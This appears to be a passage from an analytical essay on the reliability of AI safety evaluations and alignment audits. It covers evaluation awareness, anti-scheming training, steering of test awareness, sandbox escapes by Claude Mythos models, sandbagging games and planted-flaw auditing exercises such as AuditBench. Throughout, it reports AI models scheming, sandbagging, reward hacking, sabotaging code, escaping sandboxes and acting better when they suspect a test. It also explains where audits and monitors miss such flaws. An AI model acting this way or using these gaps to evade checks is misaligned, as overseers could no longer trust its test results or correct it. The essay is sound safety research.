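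All of this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks that are hard to check, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Held-out benchmarks can't catch these errors in tasks that nobody can write a benchmark for.

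Evaluation awareness has not been ruled out either. In searches on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more signs of recognising the audit. On a scale from 1 (no sign) to 10, the untrained models averaged 1.000 and 1.002. But the judge scored only what the models wrote, so a model that recognised the audit without showing it in its output would also have scored 1.

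## Experiments on whether the model recognised the test

Chen and colleagues' audit could not detect when a model recognised a test without saying so. Such unspoken recognition is a serious problem because a flawed model that recognises most of its tests can score nearly as well as a safe one.

Suppose a flawed model recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those. It passes each of the other tests with probability q. If the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability:

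(r + (1 − r)q)ⁿ

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but badly half the time when it doesn't (q = 0.5). If it has a 90% chance of recognising each of 20 tests, it has about a 36% chance of passing them all. A sound model that always passes is then only 2.8 times as likely to get that result.

| Share of tests recognised | Flawed model's chance of passing all 20 | Likelihood ratio in favour of a sound model |
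|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 315 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 1.1 |

Even these figures usually make the tests look more reliable than they are, because they treat recognition in one test as independent of recognition in the next. Tests from the same team tend to share features, such as invented company names or a password left in plain view. Suppose all 20 tests share one giveaway, which the model has a 90% chance of being able to spot. The chance of recognition on any single test is still 0.9, but the model now recognises either all the tests or none, so it passes all 20 about 90% of the time. If there are four batches of five tests, each with its own giveaway, it passes all 20 about 67% of the time.

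Adding tests doesn't solve the problem either. A hundred independent tests would cut the flawed model's chance of a perfect record to 0.6%, but if the tests share a giveaway, the chance stays at 90%.

Recognition misleads the evaluator only if the model suspects a test more often in tests than in real use. If the model also mistakes a fraction f of real conversations for tests, its failure rate is (1 − r)(1 − q) in tests and (1 − f)(1 − q) in real use. With r = 0.9, q = 0.5 and f = 0.2, it fails in 5% of tests and 40% of real conversations. If r and f were equal, the failure rate in tests would match the rate in real use.

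Needham and colleagues tried to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using tools. All the models guessed "test" too often, so f was well above zero. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers asked them directly, which sometimes gave them a hint. The results show what models could recognise when asked, which may differ from what affects their behaviour when nobody asks.

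### Training o3 not to scheme

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on one of the most thorough attempts to separate a technique's effect from evaluation awareness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming, the hidden pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share.

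The researchers began with a short set of written principles, the most important of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception. They gave a model these principles and had it work through training scenarios, reasoning about how the principles applied. They then selected good examples, removed the principles from the prompts, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. After that, they used reinforcement learning, in which a grader given the principles scored the model's responses.

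The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, designed to be very different from the training scenarios. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Simple overfitting to the training scenarios is unlikely to explain such a large fall on such different tests. But after training, the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

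The researchers tested whether this mattered by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited version. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test of alignment, and more common when it didn't. Since the scenario stayed the same, this is causal evidence that awareness reduces covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that awareness caused part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%.

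It is harder to work out how large a part awareness plays. Suppose the invented developer's untreated model recognises a fifth of the test conversations as tests. It misleads the user in 5% of those and 23.75% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 20%. If training only raised recognition to four fifths, the overall rate would fall to 8.75%. Awareness could then explain about 11 points of the 19-point drop, and something else would have to explain the other 8.

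This calculation assumes that recognition caused the difference between 5% and 23.75%. The difference could instead arise because the model recognises the most artificial conversations, which may also be the ones with the least temptation to lie. Adding or removing the awareness directly, as Schoen and colleagues did, helps to address this problem. However, deleting a sentence about a test leaves all the clues in the scenario, so the model may still recognise the test and act accordingly. The comparison may then understate how much awareness matters.

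Awareness of being tested could explain the whole result for o3 only if it prevented about 97% of the covert actions that the model would otherwise take. Awareness alone seems unlikely to have so large an effect, but the written reasoning isn't enough to rule it out.

### Where the awareness came from

Later work at OpenAI traced some of o3's awareness to a stage of training before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. None of the practice tasks were alignment tests. Anti-scheming training is therefore not the only cause of such awareness, and a model can come to recognise safety tests without being trained on them.

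Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" as a broader term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task description includes no information about either. They compared a version of o3 from late in this ability training with the version OpenAI released. In a scenario that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

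Two explanations fit this apparently excellent result. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. The researchers say they are still working on ways to distinguish the two explanations.

In another scenario, the model learned that a high score would stop its deployment. Between the same two versions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. So reasoning about oversight can accompany worse behaviour as well as better, and an evaluator can't correct a score just by knowing how often the model reasoned this way.

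### Steering against awareness

Researchers can also try to suppress recognition inside the model, whether or not the model writes about it. They record the model's internal activity on text that reflects awareness of a test and on text that doesn't, then find a direction in that activity that separates the two. They then steer the model by shifting its activity away from awareness, hoping it will act as if it were in real use. If a model behaves well on a test but badly on the same test after steering, awareness may have been preventing the bad behaviour.

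In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried this on three open models with 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differed only in whether the names and web addresses looked real or made up. A language model marked the passages of reasoning that mentioned a test, and the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the internal activity behind those passages. The probe classified 93% to 95% of new passages correctly. The researchers then edited the 800 sets of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

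The edits clearly changed what the models wrote. Without them, between 7% and 23% of responses on HarmBench mentioned a test, depending on the model. Suppressing awareness reduced this to zero. But the researchers saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the benchmark's harmful requests. They suggest their automated judge may have been too unreliable to detect one.

They did find changes on a simpler test, in which the model could call a tool to carry out a harmful task such as forging a university transcript. These are the shares of requests naming a real institution that each model carried out:

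| Model | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

The test seems to have underestimated the danger of Qwen3, whose harmful compliance doubled when the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. The other two models became slightly safer. All three complied more often when the institution was obviously fictional, perhaps because a forged transcript from "Test University" looks harmless.

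Qwen3's result is less clear than it first appears. Its compliance rose whichever way the researchers steered it, although only slightly when they strengthened awareness. They also allowed edits up to five times as strong for suppressing awareness as for strengthening it. A strong edit might weaken refusals for reasons unrelated to awareness. It could also break the model's output, and since the researchers counted any non-empty tool call as compliance, a model too broken to make one might look safer. Testing an edit of the same size in a random direction would help. If that also doubled harmful compliance, Qwen3's result would be weak evidence about awareness.

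In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. They first trained it on documents stating that it used Python type hints (optional labels in code) during tests but not in real use, and that a certain cue always meant a test. Further training reinforced its use of type hints in tests. When the researchers steered the model against awareness of being tested, it wrote code as if it were in real use, even with the cue present.

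The researchers had calculated the steering direction from the original model, before this training. So the method didn't depend on knowing what the altered model would do, which an evaluator with an ordinary model wouldn't know either. But the altered model had no reason to protect its use of type hints. A model that was hiding a harmful goal might represent its situation differently, or might keep the goal hidden even when it no longer suspected a test.

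Anthropic used steering on Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that it had no direct evidence steering would reveal misalignment of this hidden kind. According to the LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model's internal activity showed that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in what it wrote.

This caveat greatly affects how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose steering exposes a hidden flaw with probability d and never makes a sound model look flawed. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − d) in favour of a sound model. The ratio is 5 if d is 0.8, but only about 1.1 if d is 0.1, in which case the steered test adds almost no evidence. Hua and colleagues have evidence that d can be high for a planted coding habit, but nobody knows what it is for a goal that a model is trying to conceal.

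### What the model thinks the test is about

The formula at the start of this section assumes that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. To do that, the model also has to guess correctly what the evaluator wants.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) details the study of warnings that OpenAI cited. All six OpenAI models did worse on the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases.

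Success seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the test. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its materials. This is plausible, because a warning in a file can look like an instruction that somebody planted there.

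Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also intervened. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can know it is being tested without changing its behaviour because of it.

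This changes how an evaluator should use the formula. If the model passes a recognised test with probability s, its chance of passing all n tests is:

(rs + (1 − r)q)ⁿ

Recognition hides the flaw when s is close to 1, but it makes the model look worse than it is when s is lower than q, as it may have been for models that guessed the wrong objective. A technique could therefore raise a test score just by helping the model guess what the test measures. Training on reports like the invented developer's might well do that, because it teaches the model that someone checks reports against a log.

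In December 2026, OpenAI warned that test environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An estimate of r from last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's, even if the test hasn't changed. The company has tried to reduce this problem by replaying real conversations from its records, as *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* describes. But when the model uses tools in a replayed conversation, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that it's a test.

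### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's models with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

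Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model with stricter safeguards) also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 21% to 3.1% could mean that the model has become more respectful of limits, better at recognising this sort of test, or both.

Anthropic's system card for the model includes a measure of awareness that doesn't rely on what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript from the company's behavioural audits, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts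 reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It also describes the company's reporting on the frequency of awareness as confusing and incomplete. The first criticism seems right and is the more important one. "Shaped a choice" could mean that the model abandoned a harmful plan, or that it took a risk because it thought nothing was real. A judge that reads signs of internal activity is also inferring that awareness affected the choice, which is weaker evidence than changing the awareness and observing whether the behaviour changes.

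The effect of awareness on the model's behaviour matters more than the 43% figure, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audits, but never in the 43% where awareness shapes its choices. If it would have misbehaved as often in those audits as in the rest had it suspected nothing, its rate without awareness would be 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is a modest correction. But if the model suspects a test mainly in scenarios that offer a strong temptation, the correct figure could be many times higher. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how often the model misbehaved at each level of awareness and repeating some of the audits with awareness suppressed.

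Opus 5.5's results are a small reason to doubt that awareness explains the whole improvement in the sandbox test. Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although its awareness score was about the same as Mythos 5.1's. The comparison is weak because the awareness scores come from the audits, not the sandbox scenarios, and the models differ in other ways.

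*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is a first outside attempt to measure the effect of test recognition directly. The experiment used a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

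Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor. That improvement might be real, but the newer model is also far more sensitive to information about the test, so some of the improvement could come from runs in which it worked out the test's purpose by itself. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the headline comparison covers one environment.

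The added line mentioned a benchmark and also told Fable 5.2 roughly what it measured, so this test is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's experiment with stated objectives. That may explain the apparent inconsistency with their finding that telling a model about a test makes little difference. Adding a line that mentions a benchmark but not its purpose would help to separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effect of knowing what it measures.

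### When awareness is harmless

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, recognition isn't a problem for the evaluator. In the formula, s equals q, so the chance of passing is qⁿ however many tests the model recognises. Anthropic aims for this in its document on how Claude should behave. According to cheema, Claude may point out a suspected test under that document but should act as if the consequences may be real.

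There are good reasons to prefer this aim to keeping the model ignorant. More capable models will notice more clues that a scenario is artificial, so developers may not be able to prevent recognition for long. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that training a model not to mention tests might only make its awareness harder to detect, which would deprive evaluators of one of the few signs they have.

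Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is for most users. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those tests only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

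These examples don't justify assuming that awareness is harmless in a new model. *a framework for eval awareness* points out that people wouldn't need many of these tests if they could trust a model not to behave strategically. A test that is valid only for trustworthy models is of little use for identifying untrustworthy ones.

Evaluators can instead measure whether behaviour changes when they vary the signs of a test, state different objectives or steer the model. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough. In an analysis of about 32,000 runs from six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than test awareness in the written reasoning did. This evidence is correlational, but it fits what Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview.

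Tests of dangerous abilities need the same checks, but the concern there is a misleadingly low score. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a warning in Anthropic's 2026 risk report that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. The company also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that its measurements of this are imperfect.

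All of these checks have trouble detecting a model that behaves well whenever somebody might be watching. Adding or removing signs of a test wouldn't change its behaviour, so it would look as consistent as a sound model. Anthropic accepted in its April 2026 risk report that a model could in principle decide that it can't risk being caught, and act only in ways that nobody would notice for months. The company thought it very unlikely that models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6 would do this without earlier failures that gave some warning. That judgement depends on how reliably the company's methods would find a flaw that a model was hiding.

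## Audits of models with planted flaws

How far a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on two rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of truly flawed models that the audit flags, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound models that it flags. If an evaluator gives a model a probability p of being flawed before the audit, the probability after a clean audit is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

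Suppose 100 of 1,000 models (10%) are misaligned and the audit never raises a false alarm. With a detection rate of 70%, the audit misses 30 misaligned models and clears all 900 sound ones, so 3.2% of the 930 models with a clean result are misaligned. With a detection rate of 95%, it misses only 5, and the figure falls to 0.6%. An audit that couldn't detect the flaw would leave the figure at 10%, but its clean report would look the same as one from either of the other audits.

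False alarms weaken a flag much more than a clean result. If the audit also flagged 20% of sound models, the share of misaligned models among those with clean results would rise only from 3.2% to 4.0%. But the audit would now flag 250 models, of which only 70, or 28%, would be misaligned. Staff who see many false alarms may start to discount flags, and the audit would then catch fewer flawed models in practice.

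Evaluators can estimate both rates by running auditing games with model organisms. One team plants a flaw in some of the models, and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is or which models have it.

### Four exercises at Anthropic

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden goal that involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. They then trained the model to conceal the goal. Four teams investigated it without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Because all four teams investigated the same model, the result shows how much auditors differ, but not how the same teams would have done with another flaw.

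People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer the second time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built three AI auditing agents. One investigated Marks and colleagues' model by chatting with it, using interpretability tools and searching its training data. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further step pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Outside auditors may have neither the interpretability tools nor the data search, which were key to the agent's success. The team had also used this game to develop the agent, so 42% may overestimate its success rate on an unfamiliar model.

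Another agent had an easier task because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. In 88% of runs, it built a test that correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent whose task was closest to a real audit held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and uncovered seven of ten planted quirks. Anthropic had planted these through Claude Sonnet 3.5's system prompt, without any special training. One of the three quirks the agent missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which auditors could mistake for a lack of ability.

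Anthropic's study of natural emergent misalignment used flaws that are closer to real ones. Emergent misalignment happens when a model learns a narrow bad behaviour in training and then behaves badly in other ways too. The researchers produced four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 using realistic versions of the company's training process. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their comparison models. Random guessing would pick the worse model in all four pairs about 6% of the time. A short manual review also found deception in all four variants, serious enough to have set off a major investigation if found in a real model.

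The same review found milder problems in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. Whether this audit raised false alarms therefore depends on how much bad behaviour it takes for a model to count as flagged. A real audit also has no untreated version of the model for comparison, so it is harder than ranking two models correctly.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran an auditing game that included benign models from the start. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in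 the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models.

He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Guessing by coin flip would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But he knew that each model was either a saboteur or benign, and auditors in a real audit aren't given a list of possible answers.

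On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left this out, and the average scores of the other two saboteurs looked no worse than those of the benign models. If 1% of 2,100 transcripts contained open sabotage, for example, the average would hardly change, although any one of those 21 transcripts could reveal the saboteur. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

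Treutlein and colleagues point out that the game was harder than a real audit because even their benign models misbehaved more than the publicly released Claude models. The scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with a released model. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

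### Auditors who flagged the sound models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also built three benign models that, unlike the two in the saboteur game, were meant to look suspicious. The team gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

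An auditing team of three or four people had 160 hours between them. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, so in this game they flagged benign models at a higher rate than sandbaggers.

In a second phase the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend such training to remove any sandbagging before a test. That is sensible, because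 a developer who wants an accurate score doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

The study acknowledges that ten models, counting those in a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate either rate. But a game with no convincing decoys can make auditors look better than they are, because being suspicious of everything doesn't count against them.

### Fifty-six models

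AuditBench is the largest of these exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The stronger of two methods penalised such answers directly, while the weaker one only supplied examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The combinations make 56 models.

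An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the target to continue.

How the team had planted and concealed a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger one. In the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Both groups contain the same 14 behaviours, so the flaws can't explain the gap. A developer who tried a new auditing tool only on the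 easier models could report results that closely fit its design, even if the tool added nothing on the harder ones.

The agent's success also depended on the flaw. With ordinary chat, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, it identified the deference in 41 attempts, but the transcripts distracted it from the concern for animal welfare, which it identified in only 37.

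The differences between success rates matter more than the rates themselves, since a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. AuditBench also provides no false alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. There are signs that false alarms would be a problem. One tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models then often claimed misalignment they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

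### The model that Anthropic's audit missed

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that its audit had failed to detect a model organism. The company had trained this model to evade auditing while putting bugs and flaws into code. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to avoid mentioning the behaviour in unrelated situations, but had chosen a behaviour that would be hard for an audit to find.

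Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its general claim that audits may not detect behaviour that appears rarely or never in the audit or in the company's own use of the model. It adds that the bad behaviour doesn't arise in its current internal use, so the same flaw in a real model would do no harm unless that use changed. Its monitoring of models at work does detect the behaviour, and its training monitors flag the data used to instil it.

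This is a fair description of one failure, but it limits what a clean audit can show. An audit's overall detection rate is the share of flaws that appear in the situations it covers, multiplied by the share of those that it catches. If it caught 95% of the flaws that appeared, but only 60% appeared, the overall rate would be 57%, and a clean audit would lower the 10% probability only to 4.6%. Attributing a miss to poor coverage lowers the estimated share of flaws that appear and leaves the estimated catch rate unchanged. Anthropic doesn't estimate either share, but says it relies relatively more on monitoring and internal use for flaws that appear only in narrow circumstances.

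The company's count of its own exercises is hard to follow. The main text mentions four exercises, of which the miss is the most recent, and states that auditing detected the misaligned models in all the previous ones. That implies three earlier exercises, but the footnote describes four:

| Exercise | Flawed models | Found | Built to be hard to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 1 | 1, by three of four teams | Yes |
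| Quirks planted by system prompt | 10 | 7 | No |
| Natural emergent misalignment | 4 | 4 | No |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 | 3 | No |
| Latest exercise | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Seven out of ten isn't "all" either. Both problems would disappear if Anthropic's total excludes the quirks, perhaps because they came from a system prompt rather than training. But the footnote lists them among the previous exercises. According to the footnote, the agent also found the seven with no human participation, whereas Bricken and colleagues write that a person has to review the many transcripts it produces.

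Across all five exercises, auditors found 15 of 19 flawed models (79%). Excluding the quirks, they found 8 of 9 (89%). Neither figure is a good estimate for the next audit, because the auditors, their tools and the models differed each time. The most relevant evidence about models that conceal their flaws comes from the two models built to be hard to audit. Auditors found one and missed the other.

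### How little a few successes can establish

Three successes in three attempts are compatible with any true detection rate from about 37% upwards, by the usual one-sided 95% standard. At a rate of 37%, three independent attempts would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). At that detection rate, a clean audit would lower the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 6.5%.

Seven successes out of ten give a lower limit of about 39%, almost the same as the limit for three out of three. Auditors would need 59 successes in a row to raise the lower limit to 95%. The limits on false alarms are even looser. The saboteur study had none on two benign models, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%.

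The lower limit is the lowest detection rate the data can't exclude, which isn't necessarily the most likely rate. Someone who initially thought all detection rates from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of 80% on average after three successes. A clean audit would then lower a 10% probability that a model is flawed to 2.2%. The 80% and 2.2% estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption and on the next flaw being the same sort as the first three. All three saboteurs came from one base model and similar training, and one person audited them, so the three successes are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

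| Detection rate | Basis | Probability of misalignment after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average on the hardest AuditBench models | 8.0% |
| 37% | Lowest rate compatible with three successes in three | 6.5% |
| 51% | Average on the easiest AuditBench models | 5.1% |
| 70% | Seven quirks found out of ten | 3.2% |
| 95% | Would need 59 successes in a row | 0.6% |

The table starts from 10% throughout and assumes no false alarms. It also counts each AuditBench success as a flag by the agent, which favors the agent.

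Repeating an audit helps only if a later run can catch a flaw that the first one missed. If each audit independently has a 70% chance of catching any given flaw, three clean audits in a row lower the probability that the model has a flaw to 0.3%. If the audit always catches seven kinds of flaw and never catches the other three, the probability stays at 3.2% after the second and third audits. The AuditBench results for animal welfare and deference suggest that real audits fall between these two cases, with some flaws much harder to find than others however often the same agent tries. Using a different tool then helps more than repeating the same audit.

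### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these rates come from flaws that researchers planted. The main objection to using these rates is that flaws that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find, and the exercises don't show which.

Several of the researchers suspect that planted flaws are too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an accidental flaw might be spread more widely. Treutlein and colleagues got incriminating statements from their three saboteur models partly by writing the start of a model's answer and letting it continue. They suspect that this method could fail on a more realistic saboteur, though the auditor also had examples of open sabotage from all three models.

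Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than real ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and auditors couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that had decided by itself to hide its abilities might leave traces of that decision. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the planted models couldn't do. Taylor and colleagues therefore don't claim to know whether their results overstate or understate how well auditors would detect such a model.

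A more general reason to expect natural flaws to be hard to find is that, by the time of an audit, the developer has usually noticed and trained away many of the obvious ones. Suppose that half of all natural flaws are conspicuous and half are concealed, and that an audit would catch 90% of the conspicuous flaws and 30% of the concealed ones. It would then catch 60% overall. But if training has already removed four fifths of the conspicuous flaws and one fifth of the concealed ones, only a fifth of the remaining flaws are conspicuous, and the audit would catch 42% of them overall. Anthropic similarly argues in its April report that misaligned behaviour that appears during training and survives it is more likely to be careful, strategic or covert.

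Anthropic's main reply is that the most dangerous misalignment should also be the easiest to run into. A model that is misaligned in most situations has more opportunities to do serious harm, but it also gives auditors more chances to catch it. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may be sound everywhere else. In its August 2026 risk report, the company keeps this distinction and is less confident about the second kind, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentator's review (thezvi, 2026).

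thezvi doubts that the division should comfort anyone, because the circumstance that sets off the behaviour might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot. A flaw of that sort would be rare in audits and present when it mattered most. The objection seems right. Anthropic itself accepts that the situations which bring out a rare flaw may be related to the situations which offer a good opportunity, though it expects such overlaps to be uncommon.

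A better reply is to plant a greater variety of flaws, as AuditBench tried to do. Nobody knows which of its training methods comes closest to the way flaws arise in the most advanced models, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditing tools on many kinds of model. A tool that works on all of them has a fair chance of working on a natural flaw. By this standard, the emergent misalignment study deserves more weight than its sample of four models would suggest, because Anthropic produced them with realistic versions of its ordinary training. However, all four were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which is far less capable than Mythos Preview.

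Audits may not transfer well from one model to another. In a post about its search for interesting failures, Anthropic warns that its scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was working with at the time. A different model may fail less often partly because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Audits can detect some natural flaws, but they miss others. Bricken and colleagues' agent found real oddities in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the audit was. METR was concerned about evaluation awareness. It also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that the audit had missed, so it thought there might be more.

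Developers could use such cases to estimate an audit's detection rate without planting flaws, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that after a model's release, users who don't know what the audit found report 20 flaws, and 14 of them were already on the auditors' list. The audit's detection rate for flaws of that kind is then roughly 70%. The estimate covers only flaws that users can notice, so it would be too high for a flaw that a model hides from both users and auditors.

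## What deployed systems show

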